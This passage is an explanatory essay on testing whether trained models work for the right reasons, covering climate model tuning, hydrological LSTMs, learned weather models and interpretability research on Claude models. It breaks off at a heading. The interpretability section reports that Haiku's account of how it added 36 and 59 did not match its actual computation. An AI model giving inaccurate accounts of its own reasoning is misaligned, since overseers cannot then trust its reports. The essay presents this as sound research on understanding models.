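Errors can cancel because modellers tune their models, which means calibrating parameters such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Even a group that never tunes its model to past temperatures knows what those temperatures were and may prefer design choices that bring the model closer to them. Each group tunes its model differently, and groups used to publish little about how they did it. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that some tuning is unavoidable and that it makes modules less separate, because a parameter set to improve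 the whole model may be correcting for a fault in a different module.

Aerosols are fine airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight and so offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases, though nobody knows exactly how much. The two invented models below simulate the same past warming.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heat trapped by greenhouse gases so far (W/m²) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Effect of aerosols so far (W/m²) | −1.0 | −1.75 |
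| Warming for each W/m² | 0.5 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming so far | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse gases trap 5.0 W/m² and the air is clean | 2.5 °C | 4.0 °C |

At least one of the models matches past temperatures for the wrong reasons. This is another case of Beven's equifinality. Measuring the effect of aerosols would resolve it, but collecting more temperature records of the same kind would not.

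CESM2 shows how tuning can have side effects. *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (2019) reports that part of the rise in climate sensitivity came from changes made so the model would reproduce twentieth-century temperatures. The developers made the model less sensitive to aerosols, which also altered how its clouds respond to warming. The finished model matched the present climate very well.

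Some other sensitive models did not match past temperatures. Zelinka and colleagues ask whether the models that did match relied on unreasonably strong cooling from aerosols. They also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve this error. The extra sunlight in these models falls mostly on the Southern Ocean, which carries heat into the depths, and much of the warming would therefore not yet have reached the surface.

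A very different climate provides a better test, for the same reason that Klemeš wanted hydrologists to test a model on wet years after calibrating it on dry ones. In 2021 Zhu and others used CESM2 to simulate the last ice age at its coldest. The simulation became unstable, though the previous version had not. When scientists put back the older formulas for droplets and ice crystals, the model behaved as expected. They then found that the newer formulas contained wrong values for the concentration of particles, and corrected them. The swap alone might have worked by introducing a compensating error, so finding a specific mistake in the part they had swapped makes the diagnosis much more convincing.

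In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence, including observed warming, past climates and studies of clouds, and judged a sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C likely. It used this evidence to adjust its projections of global temperature instead of relying on the unadjusted average of the CMIP6 models. It kept the hot models, since they can still help show what a region would be like once the world has warmed by 2 °C, even if they reach 2 °C too early. In Parker's terms, a model can be adequate for this purpose even if it is inadequate for projecting global temperature.

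### Advice for neural networks

O'Loughlin and colleagues want climate scientists who use neural networks to aim for component-level understanding too. They recommend that these scientists help build the networks, assign known physical functions to parts of them, and document the training and any errors they find. They also suggest an intercomparison project for learned models.

Their best example is a network by Beucler and others that replaces the formulas for storm clouds in a climate model. Its designers added layers that force the results to conserve energy and water, so they knew which part of the network guaranteed this. In a climate like the one in the training data, a network without these layers made smaller errors. In a climate 4 °C warmer, the network with the layers did better. But another network, which was only penalised during training for breaking the conservation laws, also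 did better than the network without the layers in the warmer climate. The layers therefore made the network easier to explain but were not necessary for good predictions.

A known part can also make a network easier to repair. One learned weather model became unstable in forecasts of about ten days. Its developers suspected a step that treated the globe as a flat map, which causes errors at the poles. They replaced that step with a version for spheres, and the model then stayed stable for up to a year.

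Researchers can sometimes find meaningful parts in a network even though nobody designed them. Bau and others found groups of units in an image generator that produced trees or doors, and they could remove the trees by switching off the group that produced them. O'Loughlin and colleagues compare this to the 1995 diagnosis of the clouds. The technique was not yet in common use in climate science.

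Most researchers have not yet followed this advice. Of 178 papers on machine learning that O'Loughlin and colleagues collected from three journals in 2023, 132 used networks as black boxes. Researchers who want an explanation usually take a finished network and apply tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. These tools provide statistical understanding at best, and their results often conflict. In a survey of people who use them in various fields, 84% of those interviewed had run into such conflicts, and most respondents had no principled way to resolve them.

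Designers can also build only some of the physics into a network. A layer that conserves energy has a clear function because physicists know the law it enforces. Nobody has an equally reliable law for when a storm cloud forms, which is one reason to train a network. The layers that learn cloud formation from data have no assigned meaning, and they may interact even more closely than the modules of a climate model.

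## Neural networks that forecast rivers and weather

O'Loughlin and colleagues advise scientists to build neural networks from parts with known physical functions, so that they can trace an error to one part. Most networks that forecast rivers and weather have no such parts, but they predict about as well as the models that scientists wrote, and in many comparisons better. A trained network may reproduce some of the processes in a catchment or the atmosphere, but it may also rely on patterns in past data, such as low rivers in warm months, that will not hold once the climate or the land changes.

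### How a network keeps a memory of a catchment

Many hydrologists now use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the weather one day at a time. It carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each day to the next and updates every number by the rule

new value = f × old value + i × g

Here g is new information, i is the share of it to add, and f is the share of the old value to keep. The network computes all three from the day's weather, its own results for the previous day and fixed properties of the catchment, such as soil type and steepness. A final step turns the memory into a predicted river flow.

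If the forget gate f stays at 0.9 and nothing new is added, a value in the LSTM's memory falls to 35% of its size in ten days, much as a linear store drains. If f stays near 1 in freezing weather and drops on warm days, the value behaves like a snowpack. But nobody assigns these roles, and an ordinary LSTM has no rule that conserves water.

### Rivers without gauges

Hydrologists usually calibrate a storage model on a river's own flow record, but many rivers have no record. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could simulate a river's flow without one. They used about 30 years of daily data from 531 catchments in the United States, ranging from 4 to 2,000 km² and from wet to very dry. They trained LSTMs on some of the catchments, simulated flow in the others, and rotated the groups, so each network simulated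 only rivers whose flow data it had not been trained on.

The LSTMs had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.69. SAC-SMA, a storage model calibrated separately on 15 years of flow data from each catchment, had a median of 0.64, and the National Water Model of the US agency NOAA had 0.58.

The test conditions favoured SAC-SMA, which makes the result more impressive. The comparison is also a large version of Klemeš's proxy-basin test, which hydrologists had seldom attempted. The result weakens Beven's argument from the uniqueness of place. Nobody can see what lies under a catchment, but in most cases its climate and visible features evidently provide enough information for records from other rivers to be useful.

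As LSTMs continued to outperform storage models, some hydrologists concluded that the data contained more information than their theories had used. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, largely closed the performance gap without putting a network inside the model. Xia started from a simple storage model with 11 parameters per catchment and, with help from AI agents, looked for systematic errors, took remedies from the hydrological literature, and kept those that improved results on a separate set of data. The finished model, CaRT⁺, has 14 states and 35 parameters per catchment. The table gives median efficiencies for years not used for fitting. The entity-aware LSTM is a variant that handles a catchment's fixed properties separately from its weather.

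| | Britain (602 catchments) | United States (593) | Australia (505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRT⁺ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 |

Averaging three LSTMs still gives slightly better results than averaging several versions of CaRT⁺, by 0.003 to 0.012. The Australian result is the most persuasive because Xia had developed the model without using those catchments.

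Many of the improvements come from representing how patches of a catchment start to shed water at different degrees of wetness. Beven's unevenly absorbent patch of ground is a simple example. Hydrologists already knew about these effects, so the LSTMs' lead may have come more from combining known processes better than from capturing unknown ones. But equal scores do not show that CaRT⁺ has the right stores. Nor do they show that it works like an LSTM, just as they did not show that the two-store models A and B worked alike.

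### Soil moisture and snow in the memory

Researchers can compare a network with a catchment by looking for familiar quantities in the network's memory. In *Hydrological Concept Formation inside Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) examined whether the memory reflects the stores of water that hydrologists consider important for river flow, including soil water and snow. They used probes, which are small additional models that estimate a quantity such as soil moisture from the numbers in the memory.

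The researchers conclude that the LSTM contains information about soil moisture and snow, and that hydrologists can use it to estimate soil moisture. The result held under different initial conditions and in several comparison experiments. It is a discovery about the network because the training target was measured river flow, not soil moisture or snow. A network that only memorised typical flows for each season would be unlikely to contain such information.

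A successful probe can still mislead. Suppose that a real catchment works like the two-store model B, whose upper store is the slow one, and that training has produced a network that works like model A, which gives the same river flow. A hydrologist who measures the water in the real upper store could fit a probe to the two numbers in the network's memory, and would find that

water in the real upper store = network's upper store + 0.8 × network's lower store

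This formula is exact for any sequence of storms, so the probe scores perfectly. But if someone halves the time constant of the network's upper store to represent paving, the computed flood peak rises far less than the real one would.

A probe therefore shows that the network's memory contains information about soil water, but not that this information affects the forecast the way soil water affects the river's flow. A stronger test would be to raise the numbers in the memory that encode soil moisture, keep the weather inputs the same, and check whether the network predicts as much extra flow from the next storm as wetter ground would produce.

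### Warmer air and heavier rain

It is easier to change the network's weather inputs. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, trained an LSTM on 15 catchments in California, then raised the temperature in its input data. They did the same with three conventional models. In all three, more water ran off in winter and less in summer, and the share of rain and snow that reached the river fell because more water evaporated. The LSTM's runoff shifted between seasons in a similar way, but Wi and Steinschneider judged its response unrealistic in some catchments. Adding a conventional model's output to its inputs sometimes helped. An LSTM trained on more than 500 catchments responded more realistically.

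Training on more catchments did not fully solve the problem. Wi and Steinschneider (2024) repeated the experiment around the Great Lakes in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*. A network trained on catchments across the country matched the conventional models better on the timing of flows, but still predicted an unrealistically large loss of water under warming, about 25%.

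A likely reason is that in past data, warm days also tend to be sunny, and sunshine supplies much of the energy for evaporation. A network can use temperature as a stand-in for sunlight and forecast well as long as the two rise and fall together, but greenhouse warming raises the temperature without a matching increase in sunlight. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* finds a similar problem in snowy regions, where LSTMs attribute flow from melting snow to the air's demand for water, which also increases in spring.

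These studies use conventional models as the standard, but those models could share a mistake. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing models against requirements that follow from physics or from the properties of the catchment. They first show that a model can earn a high efficiency score despite a physical error. They fitted two simple models to the same river flow, one with a hidden loss of 15% of its water. The sound model scored 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93, and a widely used guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

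Their benchmark therefore consists of 37 experiments on invented weather, mostly for a single invented catchment. Many run a model twice with one thing changed. One of the 32 models was an LSTM from the same family as a network that forecasts floods worldwide. The LSTM computes only river flow, so 26 of the experiments, most of which need figures for evaporation, stored water or heat, could not be applied to it. It passed five of the other 11 and failed six. The table shows some of the experiments it passed and some it failed.

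| Change | Requirement | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to ten times larger (526 mm of extra rain) | At least 10% of the extra rain runs off | 7% runs off |
| Two years without rain | Flow keeps falling | Flow stays near 0.3 mm per day |
| Air 3 °C warmer, same rain | Runoff falls by at least 0.10 mm for each extra mm the air could take up | Falls by 0.088 mm |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changes by no more than 5% of that rain | Falls by 8.4% |
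| One storm of 120 mm added | Flow is never lower afterwards | Later falls 0.18 mm per day below the original run |
| Same storm of 60 mm on wetter ground | More water runs off | 16.4 mm more runs off |
| A storm added on one day | Nothing changes before that day | Nothing changes |

The result for the largest storm is the most worrying for flood forecasting. The invented catchment's soil can hold only 320 mm of water, so it could not have absorbed nearly all of the extra rain. In a simple storage model that conserves water, 56 to 100% of the extra rain ran off.

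The usual LSTM design limits how large a flow the model can predict. Each number that leaves the memory lies between −1 and 1, and a plain LSTM computes the flow as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The predicted flow therefore cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on past floods sets this limit, and a larger storm does not raise it, whereas the outflow from a linear store always increases in proportion to the water in it.

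In the warming test, the LSTM's predicted runoff changed in the right direction every time, but too weakly in three of five versions of the weather. The response became stronger when Li and colleagues also updated the catchment's fixed climate properties to match the warmer record. So the network had linked only part of the effect of warming to daily temperature, and had also learned a pattern across catchments, that rivers in warmer places carry less water.

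Some of these failures may be due more to the test than to the network. The LSTM was trained on real rivers, and an invented catchment may be very different from any of them. Li and colleagues also had to make up values for some of its usual inputs, and they warn that they cannot always tell whether the network is violating physics or responding to unfamiliar data. Another of the six failures, a large difference between hourly and daily data, arose because this network has no input for the length of a time step.

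Conventional models passed 76% of the experiments that applied to them, and the seven models that involve machine learning passed 74%, so the conventional models were not clearly better. When Li and colleagues withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models they could test showed no change.

LSTMs have done better on real floods, staying fairly accurate for rare floods in the United States even when their training data contained no floods of that size. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared LSTMs with hybrids, which combine a network with a conventional model. The two did about equally well in most cases, but in the most extreme ones the hybrids had slightly smaller errors and could produce higher peaks. This is consistent with the ceiling mattering only for the very largest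 floods.

These experiments test whether a network has learned a process or only a pattern, and they do so better than scoring it on another ten years of data from the same river. In the past record, rain, temperature and season vary together, so a network can do well without getting their separate effects right. Changing only one of them reveals the errors, because they no longer cancel. By this standard, LSTMs have learned that more rain runs off wet ground and that runoff decreases in warmer air, but their predictions are unreliable for the size of that decrease and for storms far larger than any on record.

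### Adding physics to the network

If a network misjudges the effect of warming or a huge storm, an obvious remedy is to build in the physics. In 2019, Kratzert and colleagues found some evidence that physical constraints might improve their LSTMs. In *When physics gets in the way* (2026), Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined how much one common kind of hybrid model gains from such constraints.

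In these hybrids, water flows through a conventional storage model, and an LSTM resets the model's parameters every day. The hybrids were tested with three storage models on 671 British catchments. SHM is a model that a hydrologist might use, and Bucket is far too simple. The third, called Nonsense, sends rain through the slow groundwater store before the soil, a physically absurd route.

| Median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | Fixed parameters | Parameters reset daily by an LSTM |
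|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |

An LSTM without any storage model scored 0.865. All three hybrids did worse, and the one with the crudest sensible model came closest.

In one catchment, the Nonsense hybrid did about as well as the others, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined how it did so. The LSTM kept the level of the groundwater store almost constant, so water passed straight through. It also made the capacity of the soil store follow its contents, so any added water spilled out at once. As a result, the model worked roughly like a single store with a delay. Its equations still sent water through three stores in the wrong order, but daily changes to the parameters had cancelled most of the effect of this structure.

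To measure this kind of compensation in every catchment, they calculated the entropy of the LSTM's internal numbers, which is larger the more widely the numbers vary. They reasoned that if a storage model describes the catchment well, the LSTM has little to correct and its numbers vary less. The measure worked on invented data, where they knew the true model. In the British data, the LSTM without a storage model had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only eight.

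The entropy measure is open to doubt. The LSTM in the SHM hybrid has to set eight parameters instead of one flow, and that alone might make its outputs vary more. But when Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let it change only one of the eight, the entropy went up, so the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation. A referee of the draft, in *Review for HESS manuscript* (2025), saw logical problems and doubted that the findings were conclusive. The Nonsense example, which does not depend on entropy, is enough to show that a hybrid's good score is not evidence for the storage model inside it.

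Li and colleagues tested a more constrained network, whose units pass water to each other but cannot create or destroy it. In five versions saved during training, the water budget balanced to within 0.001% of rainfall, but each version failed between two and six of the other experiments. A network can conserve water and still release it at the wrong time or by the wrong route. The version saved after 27 rounds of training failed two experiments, and one saved after 2,707 rounds failed six. In that later version, wetter ground produced less runoff from the same storm.

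### Beven's criticism

In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, Beven (2026) grants that better predictions are an important result but complains that hydrologists have not explained where the improvement comes from. Beven suspects that some of it comes from correcting bad data.

Suppose that a rain gauge in a valley always records a fifth less rain than falls on the hills. A network trained on its readings can learn to compensate by predicting more flow, which improves its forecasts. This correction reflects the gauge's error rather than how the catchment behaves, so if someone moves the gauge to the hills, the network will predict too much flow. Beven notes that networks can exploit only consistent errors of this kind, because random ones contain no useful information.

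Conventional models can make such corrections too. In 2009 Thyer and others let a model multiply the rain in each storm by whatever factor best matched the modelled flow to the measured flow, and the factors ranged from 0.5 to more than 3. A hydrologist who sees a factor of 3 will suspect the data or the model. In an LSTM, the same correction would be spread over thousands of weights, where nobody would notice it.

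Beven's next objection concerns equifinality. He does not see how optimised networks solve this problem, as someone had suggested to him, because a network has far more parameters than a storage model and other sets of weights might fit the data almost as well. When he wrote in early 2026, he knew of no study that had examined this.

*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) has since provided some evidence from an experiment that arranged the same water-conserving units either as conventional stores or as a more flexible network. For each of 513 catchments, the researchers picked the best arrangement of each kind. The two had the same number of stores, one or two, in 386 catchments, but the same structure in only 173. Overall, they predicted about equally well. The data seem to determine how much memory a catchment needs better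 than they determine how its parts are connected. This supports Beven's expectation, but the models were small, so the result does not settle the matter for a full LSTM.

Beven is most critical of how hydrologists treat the catchments where networks fail. Published comparisons usually report a median, which does not show how bad the worst cases are. If the efficiency in the worst tenth of catchments fell from 0.3 to −5, the median would not change. He thinks hydrologists could learn most from these catchments. In dry regions, a few gauges may miss most of a local storm, and no model can compute a flood from unrecorded rain. Elsewhere, the error may come from averaging rain over the whole catchment, since it can matter which slope the rain falls on.

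Beven accepts that this matters little to someone who only wants to forecast tomorrow's flow or fill a gap in a record. It matters for predictions about a changed climate or catchment. He recalls with some amusement that supporters of physically based grid models claimed those models would be better at such predictions, before the models disappointed. He and a colleague made the same claim in 1982.

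His suspicion about data is plausible but hard to test with flow records alone, because a network that corrects for a bad gauge and one that has learned a real process both predict the right flow. His first recommendation is to check the data before training anything. A good place to start would be storms in which more water apparently left the catchment than fell on it.

### How a learned model steps the atmosphere forward

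A learned weather model starts from the same kind of data as a conventional one, grids of temperature, wind and pressure at many places and heights. It produces the same grids for a later time. GraphCast, for example, computes the weather six hours ahead and then uses its output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

At each step, a conventional model applies the equations of motion and heat to every cell, while a learned model carries out a long series of multiplications and additions whose weights come from training on past weather. Higgs (2026), writing on a University of Reading website, says that two learned models, AIFS and FourCastNet, can already be useful in some operational settings because they run faster than conventional models at comparable accuracy.

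These models still depend on physics indirectly. As Higgs explains, their training data combine observations with runs of conventional models, which fill in the weather where nobody measured it. A network that reproduces these data closely has therefore learned partly from the physical equations. It may also have learned the conventional model's mistakes, especially over regions with few observations.

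Training can also make a network's forecasts less realistic. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 m/s to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is either perfect or wrong by 30 m/s in both places, so its squared errors add up to 900 on average. A forecast of 15 m/s for both towns is wrong by 15 m/s in each, so its squared errors add up to 450. Training that minimises squared error will favour the second forecast, although the weather it describes cannot occur. Forecasters can reduce the problem by training a network to produce several possible outcomes, as an ensemble does. A lower average error does not by itself show that the network's storms behave like real ones.

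### Saliency maps and adjoints

Higgs asks how to tell whether such a model gives the right answer for the right reasons. One tool is the saliency map, which shows how strongly a chosen result depends on each number in the input. If raising the input temperature in one cell by 1 °C would raise the wind forecast for a town tomorrow by 0.2 m/s, the map has the value 0.2 at that cell.

Finding these values by trial would mean running the model once for every input number, or 300 million times for ECMWF's 2006 model. Working backwards from the result is much quicker. This means calculating how the result depends on the last step, then how that step depends on the one before, and multiplying the dependences together until one reaches the starting data. For a neural network, the training software already does this calculation.

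Weather forecasters have long used the same method with conventional models. They write a second program, the adjoint, which carries sensitivities backwards through the model's equations, and use it in data assimilation to find a starting state that fits the observations. Higgs points out that a saliency map is in effect an adjoint sensitivity for a network, and shows maps by Baño and others (2025) that compare a physical model with a learned one. Such a comparison can reveal that the network relies on a shortcut. One sign is a storm forecast that depends on a disturbance upstream in the physical model but on an unrelated distant region in the network.

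Vonich and Hakim used these sensitivities to alter GraphCast's starting data and improve its forecasts of past weather. The altered data usually helped Pangu-Weather far less than GraphCast, so much of what the sensitivities had picked out was specific to GraphCast rather than a property of the atmosphere. Even when both models improved, as they did for the 2021 heatwave, the sensitivities may not have reflected the atmosphere, because two networks trained on similar records could share a fault.

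Saliency maps also show only how a model responds to small changes in its input. An LSTM might respond correctly to an extra millimetre of rain in an ordinary storm, and so have a sensible saliency map, but barely respond to an extra 500 mm.

### Testing learned physics in the atmosphere

As with rivers, the most informative tests change something that rarely or never varies on its own in the training data, but whose effect is known from other sources. Researchers can add steady heating over a tropical ocean and compare the resulting waves with those calculated from physical equations. They can also train the network without the most violent storms and then use it to forecast one. A network that only recombines familiar storms should underestimate the new storm's strength, as the LSTM underestimated the flood from the largest storm.

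Measuring how fast small errors grow tests a learned weather model without requiring a new kind of weather. In several learned models, errors double about as fast as in physics-based ones. Nobody trained the learned models to match this rate, so the agreement is some evidence that they have captured how large weather systems amplify a disturbance.

Lorenz's argument also predicts that making the starting error a thousand times smaller would extend a forecast of the real atmosphere by far less than 15 days, because errors in small patterns grow rapidly. The gain would be about 15 days if errors always doubled every 36 hours. A model that gained the full 15 days would be missing the rapid growth of small-pattern errors, however good its everyday forecasts were.

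## Language models: what tracing their internal computations explains

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it computes the probability that the token comes next. A program then adds one token to the text and runs the network again. Anyone with a model's files can repeat a run exactly, or change any number inside the network and run it again, whereas no one can repeat the Ahr flood with one bridge removed.

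As with other trained networks, reading a language model's weights does not explain how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the computations inside a trained neural network that produce its outputs. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure and what to change. An experiment on a much simpler machine illustrates this difficulty.

### A chip with nothing hidden

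Many neuroscientists hope that recording enough data from the brain will lead to understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's usual methods of analysis on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers already understand. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and all their connections. A simulation built from this map can run old video games, and Jonas and Kording could record or alter everything in it.

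"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the few hundred that remained, disabling some stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" after the game that stops without it. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

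Other analyses were misleading too. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. One method correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but identifying them reveals little about how the chip computes.

Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses produced this description. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a game, which uses many functions at once. Their result is therefore evidence against these methods and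 tasks, but better ones might work.

### Replacing neurons with features

A neural network is built from artificial neurons, most of which respond to a mixture of unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, look for parts that are easier to interpret than neurons.

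The models they study process text in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and neurons then process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the neurons, made of units called features. A feature adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

Σ(output of neurons − output of features)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

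where λ is a parameter that sets how strongly training favours having few features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest substitute has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a substitute imitates the original model by running both on a varied set of prompts (texts for a model to continue). They excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original continued correctly with less than 80% confidence. The best substitute for a small 18-layer research model (not Haiku) chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases.

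A substitute that is wrong half the time explains the original poorly, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and add back whatever the features missed at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's output, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike. Hydrologists get a similarly uninformative fit when they multiply the rain in each storm by whatever factor makes the predicted flow match the measured flow. Circuit tracing does, however, show its corrections in the results, as "error nodes".

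### Drawing a graph and testing it

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is

influence = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

and the input to each feature is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and −1 from an error node. Its input is then 4, and the graph shows three arrows leading to it. A full graph may have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

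The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the activity of features inside the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the output became "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that change. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step route.

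### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows several routes from the two numbers to the answer, which fall into two main groups. One group estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other group finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

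The network needs something like the table entry because a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers cannot respond only when the sum is 5. Such a feature adds one contribution from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same total. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the feature's activation threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

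Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of different groups of features.

| Features suppressed in Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Output changes from 95 to 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Output changes from 95 to 91 |
| "6 + 9" | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 around the answer |
| Approximate size of either number | Features for the size of the sum weaken, but those for the last digit do not |

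These results support the division into two routes, but the graph predicts which route an intervention will disturb better than it predicts the resulting wrong answer. With the 6 suppressed, the output became 98, which could be explained by the network adding 9 to itself and getting a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should make the network add 6 to itself and give 92, but it gives 91.

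When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the graph for the answer showed the same features as before. The researchers suggest that training produces the ability to add and the ability to explain addition separately, since the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. So a model's description of its method is weak evidence about the method.

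Addition is an unusually easy case, because researchers can check each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from examples of text alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as taking the "6 + 9" feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". An exhaustive check isn't possible for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input.

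### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the addition example, come from these successes, so they show the method at its best. Even in these cases, the researchers say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a reader who follows a graph back to an error node cannot tell what it represents or what caused it. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output starts at the words of the prompt and passes through features, and the rest starts at error nodes. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes,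 and the team could not trace what had led to the refusal.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because B is the letter of the correct option. It does not show how the network identified 1945 as correct, which happens in the attention patterns. A standard graph also omits inactive features, even though switching a feature off can affect the answer. For example, a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features, and explaining why the model makes up a fact may require knowing what suppressed them.

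Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that two effects have the same direction, and 0 that they are unrelated). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a single arrow in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

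*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides up a network's weights instead of imitating its neurons, but nobody can compute the output from its graphs without the original model either, so it calls its explanations incomplete. It also warns that arrows based on sensitivities can understate an input's effect. If an attention step already gives nearly all its weight to one word, a small change to the input has little effect, although removing it altogether could have a large one. Saliency maps of weather models have the same weakness.

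### Words that the model could say next

The most extensive new study of 2026 uses sensitivities in a different way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, appeared in July. Like an adjoint in weather forecasting, their method works backwards from the output to calculate how it depends on the network's state at an earlier layer. But they average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

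J = average of (change in final state / change in earlier state)

The average leaves out whatever is peculiar to one prompt. Combining J with the weights that turn the final state into token scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the earlier state in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. Researchers can then list the words that the current state favours for any new text.

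In one trial, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the output contained only the sentence. In another trial, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The list showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

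Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time. A high success rate is partly expected, because the method picks directions by their effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding comparison, in which they recorded a concept's internal pattern by a different method and split it into a part made up of their directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same strength.

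A small part of the model's state determines most of what it can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts people can describe, as opposed to the brain activity that controls their breathing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The list of words accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the network's activity, so most of the computation is still unexplained. Apart from some extensions, the method is also limited to single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

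### Testing explanations on new inputs

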